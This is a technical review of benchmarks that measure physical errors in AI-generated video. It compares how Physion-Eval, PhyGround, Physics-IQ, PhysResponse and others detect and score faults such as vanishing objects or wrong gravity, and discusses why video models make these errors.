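In *Physion-Eval* (March 2026), Zhang, Jing and colleagues had experts sort faults by what they could see. The study started with 2,486 real videos. Of these, 1,734 were third-person videos of 17 physical phenomena in motion, heat and light, and 752 were first-person videos of people working in kitchens.

The researchers chose scenes with a clear physical process. They removed crowded scenes and videos with several shots, and balanced the third-person set so that each phenomenon appeared about equally often. Five models then received the first frame of each video and a caption, and produced 12,718 clips. Many scenes involved pouring, cutting, melting or breaking, so the error rates apply only to physically demanding scenes.

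The 90 annotators had degrees in science or engineering. Two of them examined each clip separately, and a more senior annotator settled disagreements. The annotators recorded when each fault occurred, explained it, rated its severity and assigned it to one of eight categories. The examples in the table come from PhysionLabs' *Physion-Eval*, the dataset published with the study.

| Category | Definition | Example |
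|---|---|---|
| Object permanence violation | Something appears, vanishes, multiplies or changes identity without a cause | One piece of broccoli becomes two (Kling 2.5) |
| Temporal coherence breakdown | The look of a lasting object changes abruptly | An object turns from white to black (Kling 2.5) |
| Material or state inconsistency | A material behaves or changes state implausibly | Butter in a hot pan keeps its sharp edges (Kling 2.5) |
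| Contact or interaction failure | Contact is missing or has the wrong effect | A finger pushes into dough and leaves no mark (Veo 3.1 Fast) |
| Causal sequence violation | An effect comes before its cause, or doesn't fit it | A kettle lights up although nobody has pressed the button (Kling 2.5) |
| Force and motion inconsistency | Motion breaks the laws of gravity, inertia or momentum | A cupboard door closes by itself (Veo 3.1 Fast) |
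| Geometric or collision violation | Objects have impossible shapes or pass through each other | A fork pierces a plate (Sora 2) |
| Other failures | The fault fits none of the other categories | The whole clip looks too smooth (Kling 2.5) |

The experts found at least one fault in 83.3% of third-person clips and 93.5% of first-person clips. Judging by the averages in the results, these rates appear to cover only 10,990 of the 12,718 clips.

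| Model | Third-person clips with a fault (%) | Faults per third-person clip | First-person clips with a fault (%) | Faults per first-person clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8 | 1.15 | 96.4 | 1.42 |
| Sora 2 | 79.2 | 1.21 | 96.6 | 1.23 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4 | 1.32 | 97.5 | 1.69 |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3 | 1.32 | 83.5 | 1.56 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1 | 1.42 | 92.0 | 1.92 |
| All five | 83.3 | 1.28 | 93.5 | 1.56 |

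Kling had the fewest faulty clips in third-person view, but Wan 2.2 did best in first-person view. Zhang and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that commercial developers concentrate on cinematic quality, which may help less when the camera moves with someone's head. The first-person sets also differed in size, with 763 clips for Sora 2 and 402 to 449 for each of the others, so the models weren't all compared on exactly the same scenes.

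The severity ratings suggest that the models differ more in how often they fail than in how badly. Faults are rated from 1 to 5, and a clip without a fault counts as 0. In third-person view, the averages range from 2.69 for Kling to 3.61 for Hailuo. Dividing each average by the model's share of faulty clips gives the average severity of those clips, which is between 3.6 and 3.9 for all five models.

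### Which failures dominate each view

Temporal coherence breakdown was one of the two most common categories in both third-person and first-person clips. The other was material or state inconsistency in third-person clips and object permanence violations in first-person clips. Part of the difference probably comes from the source videos. Many third-person scenes show materials melting, burning or flowing, which gives a model more chances to get a material wrong. In the kitchen videos, hands constantly pick up, cover and move small objects.

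The dataset's labels don't reliably separate temporal coherence from object permanence. The definition of temporal coherence excludes anything that appears, vanishes or changes identity, but annotators gave that label to a Sora 2 clip in which jam disappears from a knife and a Kling clip in which a banana turns into an orange. It is therefore safer to interpret the two categories together.

Some of the recorded faults aren't physical errors in the sense used here. The clip that looked too smooth has a fault of picture quality, and several faults under "other failures" have no explanation. The error rates come only from generated clips, so it is unknown how often these experts would have reported a fault in real videos marked in the same way.

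### One clip under every scheme

A Sora 2 clip in PhysionLabs' dataset shows how much the label depends on the scheme. In this first-person kitchen scene, the liquid in a bottle suddenly disappears after 2.9 seconds, and water that someone pours into a cup vanishes at 6.4 seconds. The annotators rated the severity 2 out of 5 and labelled the clip an object permanence violation.

This is the only label in the table that annotators actually gave the clip. The others follow from each scheme's definitions.

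| Scheme | Label for the vanishing water |
|---|---|
| *Sora Detector* | Dynamic error, disappearance |
| *VideoPhy* | Solid and fluid |
| *VideoPhy-2* | Conservation of mass |
| *PhyWorldBench* | Failure on a fluid prompt |
| *PhyGround* | Low score for continuity, and probably for displacement |
| *Physion-Eval* | Object permanence violation |

All six labels are reasonable. Conservation of mass explains why the event is impossible, while disappearance describes what the viewer sees. "Solid and fluid" describes only the scene, and would still apply if the water had stayed in the cup.

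The choice of label still affects what a developer would conclude from the totals. *Physion-Eval* counts the vanished water with vanished forks and towels, which might suggest that the model needs work on object permanence, while *PhyGround* counts it with broken streams and liquid that appears from nowhere, which points to a problem with liquids. The clip alone isn't enough to tell which diagnosis is right.

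A scheme can also miss the error. *PhyGround* assigns two to four laws to each prompt in advance. If continuity had not been one of the laws for this prompt, the vanishing water would have had no score under that law, although it could still have lowered the general score for persistence. In *VideoPhy-2*, Gemini might have described the pouring but left out the vanishing water, and an annotator would then have had to add the violation.

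### Why the error rates can't be compared

CogVideoX-5B's score depended heavily on the test. The model passed 39.6% of the time in *VideoPhy*, 25.0% in *VideoPhy-2* and never in the hard subset. The scores fell because *VideoPhy-2* used longer prompts, more complicated actions and a different rating scale, and the researchers built the hard subset from the model's failures.

The schemes also count different things. *Physion-Eval* counts clips with at least one fault, whereas *VideoPhy-2* counts broken rules in its violation scores. Suppose 100 clips are each checked against four rules, and 40 clips break exactly one rule while the rest break none. Then 40% of the clips are faulty, but only 10% of the rules checked (40 of 400) are broken.

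Stricter pass marks lower the score in a similar way. If a model meets each physical requirement 80% of the time, and the failures are independent, it passes a test with one requirement in 80% of clips. With four requirements, it passes in only

0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

of clips. A benchmark such as *PhyWorldBench*, which requires a clip to meet every standard, will therefore report lower success rates when its authors write more standards for each prompt.

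Some tests also combine physics with prompt adherence. The main scores in *VideoPhy*, *VideoPhy-2* and *PhyWorldBench* require a clip to show the event in the prompt, so the failures include physically correct clips that show something else, as they do in *Impossible Videos*. Experts in *Physion-Eval* look for physical faults and could pass those clips.

*PhyGround* reports average scores out of 5, not error rates. The paper describes a score of 3.3 as 66%, but this doesn't mean that 66% of clips obeyed the physical laws. The same average could result if every clip had moderate faults, or if some were perfect and others had severe faults.

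The models also received different information. *VideoPhy-2* and *PhyWorldBench* gave them only text, *Physion-Eval* added a first frame, and *PhyGround* supplied a first frame and the expected outcome.

The order of the models can also change with the benchmark and the camera view. Wan2.2 and Veo 3.1 tied in *PhyGround*. In *Physion-Eval*, which used the Fast version of Veo 3.1, Veo had fewer faulty clips than Wan2.2 in third-person view but more in first-person view. Anyone making a single ranking for physical accuracy would have to decide how much each kind of scene matters, which depends on the model's intended use.

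## How physical errors are detected and scored

Nearly every score in the earlier sections comes from one of three methods. An evaluator can watch a clip and judge it, compare it with footage of the real event, or measure something in it and check the result against a physical law.

| Method | What goes in | What the evaluator computes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching, by people or a model judge | The clip, often with a prompt or questions | Ratings or yes-or-no answers | Watchers miss brief and subtle faults |
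| Comparison with film | The clip and footage of the real event | How closely the two patterns of motion match | A different but possible outcome loses marks |
| Direct measurement | The clip and a physical law | Distances, times or angles, and how far they depart from the law | Some clips yield no usable measurement |

### People and model judges on the same clips

The high error rates in *Physion-Eval* are based on the judgments of trained annotators who could replay clips in slow motion. Zhang and colleagues also tested which errors ordinary viewers notice and whether AI models detect as many.

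In one study, 16 untrained viewers marked video clips as physically realistic or not. For each of five video models, viewers watched 100 third-person and 100 first-person clips. Half the clips were real, and the generated ones were chosen because they had clear physical faults. No viewer saw both the real and the generated version of a scene. Ten AI models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, also judged whether clips were realistic.

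The researchers scored viewers and judges with a statistic called Youden's J:

J = share of real clips judged realistic − share of generated clips judged realistic

If a viewer accepts 90 of 100 real clips and 60 of 100 generated ones, J is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, or 30%. A judge that accepts every clip or rejects every clip scores zero.

| | Third-person clips | First-person clips |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained viewers (range across the five video models) | 24.9–37.1% | 48.4–61.8% |
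| Best AI judge | 19.1% | 9.8% |

The AI judges were mostly too lenient. Gemini 3.0 Pro accepted more than 74% of the faulty third-person clips and 90% of the faulty first-person ones. A judge could also reject a clip for the wrong reason. In one clip, experts saw ice spray water without a cause and then grow as it melted, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a shadow fault that wasn't there.

Giving the judges more frames barely helped. When Zhang and colleagues raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's sampling rate from 1 to 10 frames per second, its J on Kling 2.5's third-person clips fell from 13.7% to 8.1%. GPT-5.2's J stayed between 2% and 3.2% on the same clips with 12, 24 or 48 frames. Extra reasoning time raised J by about two points at most. The researchers suggest that reasoning works mainly on words, so it can't recover details the model's visual component missed.

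The untrained viewers also missed many faults. If they accepted 90% of the real third-person clips, their J scores mean they also accepted between 53% and 65% of the faulty ones. The researchers may have cut out some of the faults when they removed the first 20 frames and trimmed the clips to between four and eight seconds. Viewers did better when the events were fast and when the fault involved a solid object moving or changing shape.

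The study dates from March 2026, and most of these judges now have successors. The newer models still have difficulty finding faults, as the October test of Verus-Insight showed.

### Training a judge to use motion

Many models that analyse video encode each frame separately, which loses the motion between frames. *TRAVL* (Motamed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a component that compares image patches within each frame and along the paths that a tracking program finds across frames. For a rolling ball, it compares the patches that cover the ball at successive moments, which should make a sudden jump or change of shape easier to detect.

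GPT-4o correctly answered 51.2% of the questions in the physics part of *Impossible Videos* without seeing any video, whereas guessing would give 20%. LLaVA-Next's high score on that benchmark may therefore be partly due to the wording of the questions. Testing that result requires questions that a model can't answer from the wording alone.

Motamed and colleagues built a replacement called ImplausiBench. It contains 150 real clips and 150 generated clips that start from the same frames but show something impossible. Each pair shares one question with seven possible answers, and the researchers rewrote the answers when a language model could pick the correct one without the video. GPT-4o then scored about 22% without the video, compared with 14.3% for random guessing.

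They trained the open model LLaVA-NeXT on 3,482 videos, with and without the new component. The table shows how each version classified the clips as possible or impossible. The last column gives J, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Version of LLaVA-NeXT | Real clips accepted (%) | Impossible clips rejected (%) | J (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 98.7 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| Trained without the component | 45.3 | 83.3 | 28.6 |
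| Trained with the component | 57.3 | 84.0 | 41.3 |

The component helped, but the resulting judge still rejected 43% of real clips, so it would be a poor tool for finding errors in a collection of mostly correct clips.

In a harder version of the test, the models also had to explain what happened. The trained model was right about 52.7% of the impossible clips, up from 3.3%, but its score on real clips fell from 98.7% to 47.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no special training, was right about 41.3% of the impossible clips and all of the real ones.

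### Training a judge on human ratings

The *PhyGround* researchers trained an open judge, PhyJudge-9B, on the human ratings they had collected for their 13 laws. It gives a clip a score from 1 to 5 for one criterion at a time. They trained it on clips from seven video models and tested it on clips from Veo 3.1. Their main measure was

bias = |average judge score − average human score| / average human score

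If people average 3.0 for gravity and the judge averages 3.3, the bias is 10%. Across all criteria, PhyJudge-9B had a bias of 3.3%, compared with 13.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 16.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A judge can have a low bias and still fail to pick out the faulty clips. If people score two clips 1 and 5 and the judge scores them 5 and 1, both averages are 3 and the bias is zero, even though each score is as wrong as it could be. PhyJudge-9B also had an advantage in this test because all eight video models worked from the same 250 prompts, so it had already trained on other models' versions of the test scenes.

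Among general-purpose models used as judges, Claude's scores were too high overall and Gemini's were too low. Gemini gave fluids an average score of 1.86, while people gave them 3.57. Its average rose to 3.29 when the researchers added two or three specific questions about each law to its instructions.

### Narrow yes-or-no questions

*Physics Question Scene Graph* (Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single rating with a set of linked questions. An AI model generates questions about objects, actions and physics from the prompt. If the prompt describes a ball dropping onto a pillow, the questions might be whether there is a ball, whether the ball falls, and whether the pillow dents when the ball lands. A model then answers the questions based on the clip. If the answer to one question is "no", every question that depends on it also counts as "no", because it makes no sense to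 ask about the dent if nothing fell.

This rule avoids meaningless questions but, as in *PhyGround*, a clip can lose physics marks just because the requested event is missing.

The researchers collected human ratings of 195 clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Wan 2.1. The table gives the correlation between those ratings and the method's overall score, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Who answers the questions | Full method | Without the links between questions | One broad rating each for objects, actions and physics |
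|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| People | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Both design choices helped, but who watched the clips mattered much more. The human figures are rough because people answered the questions for only 30 clips.

The AI models were good at writing the questions. GPT-5.5's questions covered 99.6% of the points in a human-written set. When shown clips, it correctly answered 88.4% of questions about objects but only 64.6% of those about physics. It tended to answer "yes", and in a clip of burning paper it described smoke rising normally when the smoke was shooting out sideways.

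*PhyMetric* (Meng and colleagues, October 2026) uses narrow questions on a larger scale, with eight for each of its 1,115 scenes. The correct answers are evenly divided between "yes" and "no". For a knife slicing a tomato, one question is whether the tomato separates after the cut. The judge also receives notes on the relevant physical law and the expected order of events, and frames from around the moment the question concerns.

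On a sample of 100 scenes, three judges gave the expected answer 66% to 75% of the time. When the researchers replaced every question with "Is this video physically plausible?", the figures fell to 47% to 49%. The design makes this fall almost inevitable, because a judge that gives the same answer to all eight questions about a clip will match about half of the expected answers, however well it understands the clip. Meng and colleagues nevertheless take the fall as evidence that narrow questions are necessary.

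Narrow questions show little benefit when scores are compared with human judgments, which is the more informative comparison. With the notes, the rank correlation between Qwen3.5-9B's scores and people's was 0.201 for narrow questions and 0.196 for the broad one. The highest correlation for any judge, with any set of notes, was 0.293. Narrow questions can help a developer see which part of a clip a judge objected to, but they don't make the judge's answers reliable.

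### Comparing a clip with film

Comparison with film avoids the need for anyone to judge the clip. In Physics-IQ, the benchmark introduced in the first section, Motamed and researchers at Google DeepMind filmed 66 scenarios from three camera positions, twice each:

66 × 3 × 2 = 396 videos

In the version that *GEOPHYS* (2026) describes, a model receives up to three seconds of a video and has to generate the next five. A program then finds the pixels that change from frame to frame, in both the generated clip and the film, and compares the two patterns of motion in four ways:

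| Measure | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Spatial overlap | Whether motion occurs in the right places |
| Spatiotemporal overlap | Whether it occurs there at the right times |
| Weighted overlap | Whether each place has the right amount of motion |
| Squared error | How much the pixel values differ |

For spatial overlap, the program divides the area where both videos show motion by the area where either does. If each has 1,000 moving pixels and they share 600, the overlap is 600 / 1,400 ≈ 0.43. A ball that follows the correct path half a second late would score well on spatial overlap but badly on timing. A clip with no motion has zero overlap, so a model can't score well on these measures by keeping everything still.

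The overlap measures do not account for what is moving, so the method is poorly suited to detecting changes in an object's identity. A ball that turned into a cube would lose few points if it followed the right path.

Like the simulations in earlier sections, film shows only one possible outcome. *PhyGround* criticises Physics-IQ for treating that outcome as the only correct one. Cui and colleagues add that small differences in the camera's position or the way an object is released can change the path on screen, even when both videos obey the physical law. Filming every event twice shows how much real outcomes vary, but two takes can't cover them all.

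In *Physics-IQ Verified* (June 2026), Rädsch and colleagues checked the benchmark, revised its prompts and filmed references, and changed how individual examples count towards the total. The table shows the effects of the new prompts and the new references separately for two models.

| Model | Old prompts, old references | New prompts, old references | Old prompts, new references | New prompts, new references |
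|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Video | 35.2 | 37.3 | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| Cosmos3-N | 25.8 | 31.2 | 23.3 | 29.1 |

The new references lowered both models' scores by two to three points. The new prompts raised Grok Video's score by about two points and Cosmos3-N's by nearly six. The models hadn't changed, so the score partly reflects how clearly the prompt describes the event.

The total is the average of the four measures, so it can hide large differences between them. With the new prompts and references, Grok Video scored 52.7 for spatial overlap but 21.4 when the timing also had to be right.

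Retrained models have since scored higher. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (October 2026) reports that, after extra training, the 16-billion-parameter model Nano scored 36.0 when it started from an image, 43.6 with an expanded prompt, and 45.1 when it started from a video. The last two figures again show how much the score depends on the model's input. Like *PhyGround*'s ratings, these are average scores, not success rates.

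### Measuring the law itself

Direct measurement doesn't require a video of the correct outcome. As described earlier, researchers use it for falling balls and, in *HumanScore*, for human joints. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 40 tasks that also cover liquids, light, melting and magnetism. Eight image-to-video models each made four clips per task, 1,280 in total.

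Most of the tasks test a relationship that holds whatever the scale of the picture. For example, if someone throws a ball at speed v and an angle of 45°, and it lands at the height it started from, its range R and maximum height H are

R = v²/g and H = v²/(4g)

so H/R = 1/4. An arc 400 pixels wide should therefore be 100 pixels high, whatever the speed of the throw or the strength of gravity. This works only if the camera views the throw from the side, which the prompt requests.

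A program measures the departure from the law, e, and usually converts it to a score with

s = 1 / (1 + |e|/a)

where a sets how strict the test is. A pendulum four times as long as another should take twice as long to swing. Suppose it takes only 1.5 times as long in the clip. The test compares the square of that ratio with the ratio of the lengths, so

e = 1.5²/4 − 1 ≈ −0.44

With the paper's value of a = 0.20, the score is about 0.31.

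Before the physics counts, a model judge, Qwen3.6-27B, rates from 0 to 100 whether the objects stay consistent and the event is visible. If C is this rating and P is the physics score out of 100, the clip's total is

0.15C + 0.85P if C is at least 80

0.15C otherwise

The table shows six tasks and the average of all 40 for four of the eight models.

| Task | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax-H3 | Cosmos3 Super | Wan2.2 14B |
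|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid reaches the same level in connected tubes | 97.0 | 98.2 | 97.7 | 93.1 |
| Light reflects at the correct angle | 96.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Merging droplets keep their total volume | 58.3 | 43.5 | 32.5 | 26.3 |
| A ball falls freely | 29.5 | 25.8 | 34.5 | 22.7 |
| Two equal balls collide | 25.4 | 26.1 | 14.5 | 14.8 |
| Ice containing a stone melts | 15.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
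| Average of all 40 tasks | 57.8 | 54.9 | 42.5 | 35.7 |

The eight models averaged 26.6 out of 100 on free fall, but 12 to 15 of those points came from a consistency check that every clip passed. On physics alone, they averaged about 14 to 17 out of 100.

Two of the melting tasks show how a model can get the right result without following the physical law. When plain ice floating in a glass melts, the water level stays the same. If the ice contains a stone, the level drops. The floating ice displaces enough water to support the stone's weight, but once the stone sinks, it displaces only its own volume. Seedance scored 95.6 with plain ice and 15.0 with the stone. A model that kept the level constant in both cases would produce a similar pattern.

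Gao and colleagues checked their measurements on 480 simple animations that obeyed the laws of physics. The average physics score was 97.5, so the program rarely penalises correct motion when the picture is clean. Generated clips are harder to measure because objects blur, change shape and cross in front of each other.

Human annotators also rated 320 generated clips. The measurements put pairs of clips in the same order as an annotator 51.6% of the time, compared with 43.4% for a model judge. Annotators agreed with each other only 56.6% of the time. Few people could tell by eye whether an arc has the right height for its width, so human ratings are a weak standard for errors of this kind.

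### Clips that yield no measurement

A tracker can't time a ball's fall if the ball vanishes halfway down. Gao and colleagues' test includes a consistency check, which 43% of clips from the ten lowest-scoring tasks failed, compared with 11% from the 15 highest-scoring. A clip without a usable measurement gets no physics marks, even if the tracker is at fault. The score also drops sharply when the consistency rating falls below 80. A clip with perfect physics scores 97 at a rating of 80 but less than 12 at 79. The researchers keep the separate measurements, which developers need to distinguish an object that fell incorrectly from one that the tracker lost.

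In *PhysQ2QBench*, published in November 2026, Cui and colleagues treat missing evidence differently. They test up to five aspects of a scene. For falling balls, the questions are:

- whether a released ball falls;
- whether it lands later when released from higher up;
- whether the lower of two balls lands first;
- whether one ball's distance and time fit the law;
- whether the fall times of two balls have the right ratio.

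In most of the numerical tests, the score is the smaller of the measured and expected ratios divided by the larger. If a distance should quadruple but only triples, the score is 3/4 = 0.75. The two proprietary models, Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax-H3, averaged 0.76 for measurements of a single object and 0.67 for comparisons between objects.

When the program can't measure something, Cui and colleagues still count it in the combined score, which they calculate as a range. Suppose a clip has four equally weighted comparisons, two that score 0.8 and 0.6 and two that can't be measured. The average would be 1.4/4 = 0.35 if both missing scores were 0, and 3.4/4 = 0.85 if both were 1. A range this wide doesn't support a firm conclusion about the clip.

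Sometimes only part of a test is possible. In one clip, two blocks took 65 and 49 frames to slide down separate ramps. The ratio of their times, 1.33, is easy to measure, but comparing it with the physical law requires evidence that both blocks dropped the same height.

Measurements also have errors. On 40 simulated videos of light bending as it enters another material, the program's average error in the angle was only 0.1°. Its stated margins of error should have included the true angle 95% of the time, but did so in 34 of the 40 videos, or 85%.

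### Choosing a method for each kind of error

The table matches the main classes of error with the methods that suit them best.

| Error | Suitable method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that vanish, multiply or change identity | People, or a judge with questions about number and identity | The change may be very brief |
| Wrong speed of a fall, swing or roll | Direct measurement | The tracker must follow the object throughout |
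| A wrong path after a known start | Comparison with film | Small differences at the start can change the path |
| A liquid level that doesn't rise | Direct measurement in a clear, straight-sided container | Reflections can hide the surface |
| Wrong splashes, smoke or shattering | People | Many outcomes are possible |
| Impossible poses or joint speeds | Measurement of a fitted skeleton, with a human check | The software may fit a normal body to a distorted one |
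| Effects that precede their causes | People, or a judge with questions about the order of events | The judge needs frames from the right moments |

Model judges seem most useful for simple, visible facts. In *PhyMetric*, they gave the expected answer to 90% of questions about the number of objects but only 66% of those about appearance. An expected answer usually requires both the clip and the judge to be right, so the 90% figure suggests that the judges count fairly well.

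Newer judges may also be reliable for direction and order. For *PhysQ2QBench*, Cui and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol on videos with known answers, and it gave exactly the right score for 95.3% of them. But many of the answers came from a physics simulator, which normally shows what a judge would expect to happen, so the result is weaker evidence that GPT-6.1 Sol would notice an impossible event.

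A developer can combine the methods by first checking that the objects persist and then measuring how they move. For a ball rolling behind a screen, a viewer or judge can check whether the same ball comes out, and a tracker can check whether it comes out on time. Using both checks can catch a ball that changes colour behind the screen as well as one that comes out a few frames late.

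## Why the models make physical errors

Researchers have proposed three main causes. First, training rewards clips for looking right, not for obeying physical laws. Second, ordinary web video shows few clear, complete physical events. Third, a network may copy the outcome of similar training videos instead of learning the rule behind them. A single error may have more than one of these causes.

### A training formula that favours appearance

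As the glass that never fills shows, a physically wrong movement may change few pixels, so the usual training formula barely penalises it.

Chefer, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *VideoJAM*, tested how much the order of frames matters to this formula. They shuffled the frames within each of 35,000 training videos, added noise to the shuffled and unshuffled versions, and compared a model's training error on the two. A model that used frame order should have had a much larger error on the shuffled videos, but the errors were almost the same for about the first 60 of the 100 generation steps. Those early steps determine the broad movement in a clip.

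The researchers then trained the model to predict optical flow as well as the picture. If v and w are the targets for picture and motion, and v̂ and ŵ are the predictions, training reduces the average of

‖v̂ − v‖² + ‖ŵ − w‖²

After this training, shuffling the frames clearly raised the error. The two models aren't quite comparable, because the retrained one also received a noisy map of the motion as input. Shuffling is also a much cruder fault than most physical errors. A clip of a glass that never fills has its frames in the right order, so a model could be sensitive to shuffling and still generate it.

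Chefer and colleagues doubt that a lack of data explains all physical errors. A larger model of the same type generated a jogger who kept stepping on the same leg, although the model's training data contained plenty of jogging.

### Copying similar cases

The best-known evidence of copying comes from *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (November 2024), for which Kang, Yue and colleagues simulated a flat world of coloured shapes. Each video showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball flying in a curve under gravity. The researchers trained the motion-generating networks from scratch on these videos. They then showed each model the first three frames of a new video, which reveal how fast the balls are moving, and measured the average error in the balls' velocity in the frames it generated.

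Using a larger model and more training videos reduced the error when the new videos were within the range of the training data. For the ball at constant speed, the error fell from 0.022 with a small model and 30,000 videos to 0.012 with a model of 310 million parameters and 3 million videos. The measuring program alone accounted for 0.010. When the ball's size or speed was outside the training range, the larger model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. More data didn't reliably reduce it. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

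Further tests suggested that the models were imitating training examples instead of applying a rule. Kang and colleagues trained one model only on slow and fast balls, then showed it a ball moving at medium speed. In the video it generated, the ball tended to speed up or slow down towards a speed from the training set. When they narrowed the gap between the training speeds, the model usually got the speed right.

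In another test, researchers trained a model on videos of fast balls and their mirror images, so that the balls moved in both directions. In the videos the model generated, slow balls sometimes reversed direction without cause, which breaks the law of inertia. The model may have been copying the most similar training video, in which the ball moved the other way.

The researchers trained the models on red balls and blue squares, then showed them blue balls and red squares to see which features they matched first. In all 1,400 tests, the object kept its colour and changed its shape. The researchers also compared other pairs of features and found the order of priority was colour, size, velocity, then shape, although size had only a slight advantage over velocity. Kang and colleagues suggest that objects in generated videos may deform because the models give shape low priority. But colour always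 predicted shape in this training set, so it contained no examples of the two varying separately.

The models also made mistakes when the picture didn't contain enough detail. If a ball and a gap differed in width by about a pixel, a model couldn't determine whether the ball would fit through, and more training wouldn't supply the missing information.

Later work, such as the PISA study of falling objects, supports the finding about range. It is less certain whether models always imitate the most similar training example.

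### Asking for a different value

If a prompt asks for stronger gravity than a model has seen, and the model copies the nearest case, it should produce the strongest gravity it has seen. Under a rival explanation, it should drift back towards a single default, such as Earth's gravity. Khanbayov and Kurban tested both predictions in *PhysWeep* (September 2026).

The researchers used simple simulated scenes in which a plain disc flew, bounced, slid or swung. They gave three open image-to-video models a first frame and a prompt describing one of six properties, such as gravity, friction or bounciness. They repeated each request with several seeds, the numbers that determine a clip's random starting noise. They then tracked the disc in the generated clips and calculated the property from its motion.

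A graph of measured against requested values has a slope of 1 if the model follows the prompt and 0 if the request has no effect. Simulated videos gave a slope of 1.0001, which shows that the measurement works. The table gives the results for gravity in scenes with a thrown disc.

| Model | Clips with measurable motion (%) | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video | 20 | −0.015 | −0.090 to 0.039 |
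| CogVideoX-5B | 80 | 0.070 | −0.168 to 0.305 |
| DynamiCrafter | 64 | −0.025 | −0.466 to 0.480 |

LTX-Video's disc usually stayed near its starting position. CogVideoX produced smooth falls, but their acceleration depended on the seed. With one seed, the acceleration was about 11.4 m/s² whether the prompt specified 5 or 15 m/s². With another, it was about 7.1 m/s². The two values average 9.25 m/s², which is close to Earth's gravity, but neither seed produced that acceleration.

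Khanbayov and Kurban calculated how much of the variation came from the seed:

seed share = variance between seeds / (variance between seeds + remaining variance)

The share was 0.92 for CogVideoX's thrown disc and above 0.98 for all three models' bouncing balls, but only 0.34 for DynamiCrafter's thrown disc. Eight combinations of model and property had enough data to compare the nearest-case and single-default explanations, and neither explanation fitted any of the eight.

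This revises the nearest-case explanation but does not refute it. Kang and colleagues' models were given first frames that showed the ball's speed, whereas these models had to turn a description into motion, which they may never have learned to do. In a smaller test, DynamiCrafter was given two frames whose contents depended on gravity, but the discs in its videos still hardly fell.

The seed also appears to have set the disc's starting state, so some of the seed's effect may come from the first frame instead of the noise. The models were fairly old, and ten of the 18 combinations of model and property produced no measurable motion.

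### Changing the description but not the picture

In October 2026, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues used more realistic scenes and newer models in *PhysicsLENS*. They took first frames from 80 robot scenes and wrote a matching prompt for each. For 30 of the scenes, they wrote a second prompt that kept the task but changed a physical property, such as making the tea in an ordinary teapot as thick as molasses. The other changes were to an object's weight or elasticity, or to the condition of a surface.

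Four models generated 439 usable clips, 119 of them from the altered prompts. Annotators gave each clip two ratings from 1 to 4, one for how plausible the visible physics was and one for how well the clip showed the stated property. In the table, a clip counts as plausible if its first rating was 3 or 4, and as not showing the property if its second rating was 1 or 2.

| Model | Clips from altered prompts | Plausible | Plausible but not showing the property |
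|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29 | 13 | 5 |
| MAGI 4.5B Distill | 30 | 21 | 21 |
| Wan 2.2 | 30 | 5 | 2 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 30 | 8 | 6 |
| All four | 119 | 47 | 34 |

The robots in MAGI's clips often barely moved, which looks plausible but can't show whether tea is thick. Excluding MAGI, 13 of the 26 plausible clips still failed to show the property. In all four models' clips, the molasses-like tea poured like ordinary tea.

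Tea that pours like water breaks no physical law, so this report counts it as a failure of prompt adherence. It is still evidence about the cause of physical errors, because it shows that a model can produce a believable pour without connecting thickness to flow. Wan 2.2 made the opposite error when it correctly left a very heavy tape dispenser in place but showed the robot's hand passing through it.

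Milkey and colleagues generated only one clip per prompt from each model, so a result for a single scene could be due to chance. The altered prompts also contradicted what the picture suggested, and the models may simply have given the picture more weight than the text.

### Gravity, friction and speed in household scenes

*PhysResponse*, from November 2026, is the largest of these tests. Its text prompts don't conflict with the starting picture because gravity, friction and starting speed aren't visible in a first frame. Li and colleagues gave ten image-to-video models 100 household scenes, each with four versions of the prompt, and produced 4,000 clips. They estimated the physical values with the simulator method described in the section on solid objects.

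A sliding object slows at a rate of μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is gravitational acceleration, so doubling one and halving the other produces the same motion. The researchers therefore varied only one value at a time in the simulator, holding the other fixed.

For gravity, the error is

|ĝ/g − 1|

where g is the requested value and ĝ is the estimate. In the MiniMax-H3 clip that matched 11.8 m/s² instead of the Moon's 1.62, the error is about 630%. MiniMax-H3 nevertheless had the lowest typical gravity error of the ten models, 73.5%. Correct simulated videos had an error of 3.6%. These figures come from the clips with the clearest measurements in each scene.

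Asking for more gravity had almost no consistent effect on the gravity measured in the ten models' videos. Within each scene, the rank correlation between requested and measured gravity was between −0.13 and 0.16 for the models, compared with 0.77 for the simulated videos.

A clip can show the right event even when its gravity is wrong. Li and colleagues checked both in 2,385 cases and found 929 with the correct event but a large gravity error, compared with only 48 that had the wrong event without a large gravity error. A test that checks only whether a can fell off a shelf would miss most of these gravity errors.

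Some correct events may also come directly from the prompt. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) gives the example of a falling apple, which may fall only because the text says so. The PhysResponse results suggest that describing the outcome in the prompt raises scores. The best score for getting both halves of a pair right fell from 42.1% to 12.0% when prompts listed only the physical values. The wording differed in other ways too, so the missing outcome may not explain the whole drop.

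### Supplying the missing data

Li and colleagues suspected that models lack examples of how changing one physical condition changes an outcome. For example, a web video of a sliding book is rarely labelled with the amount of friction, and is rarely paired with a second video in which only the friction differs.

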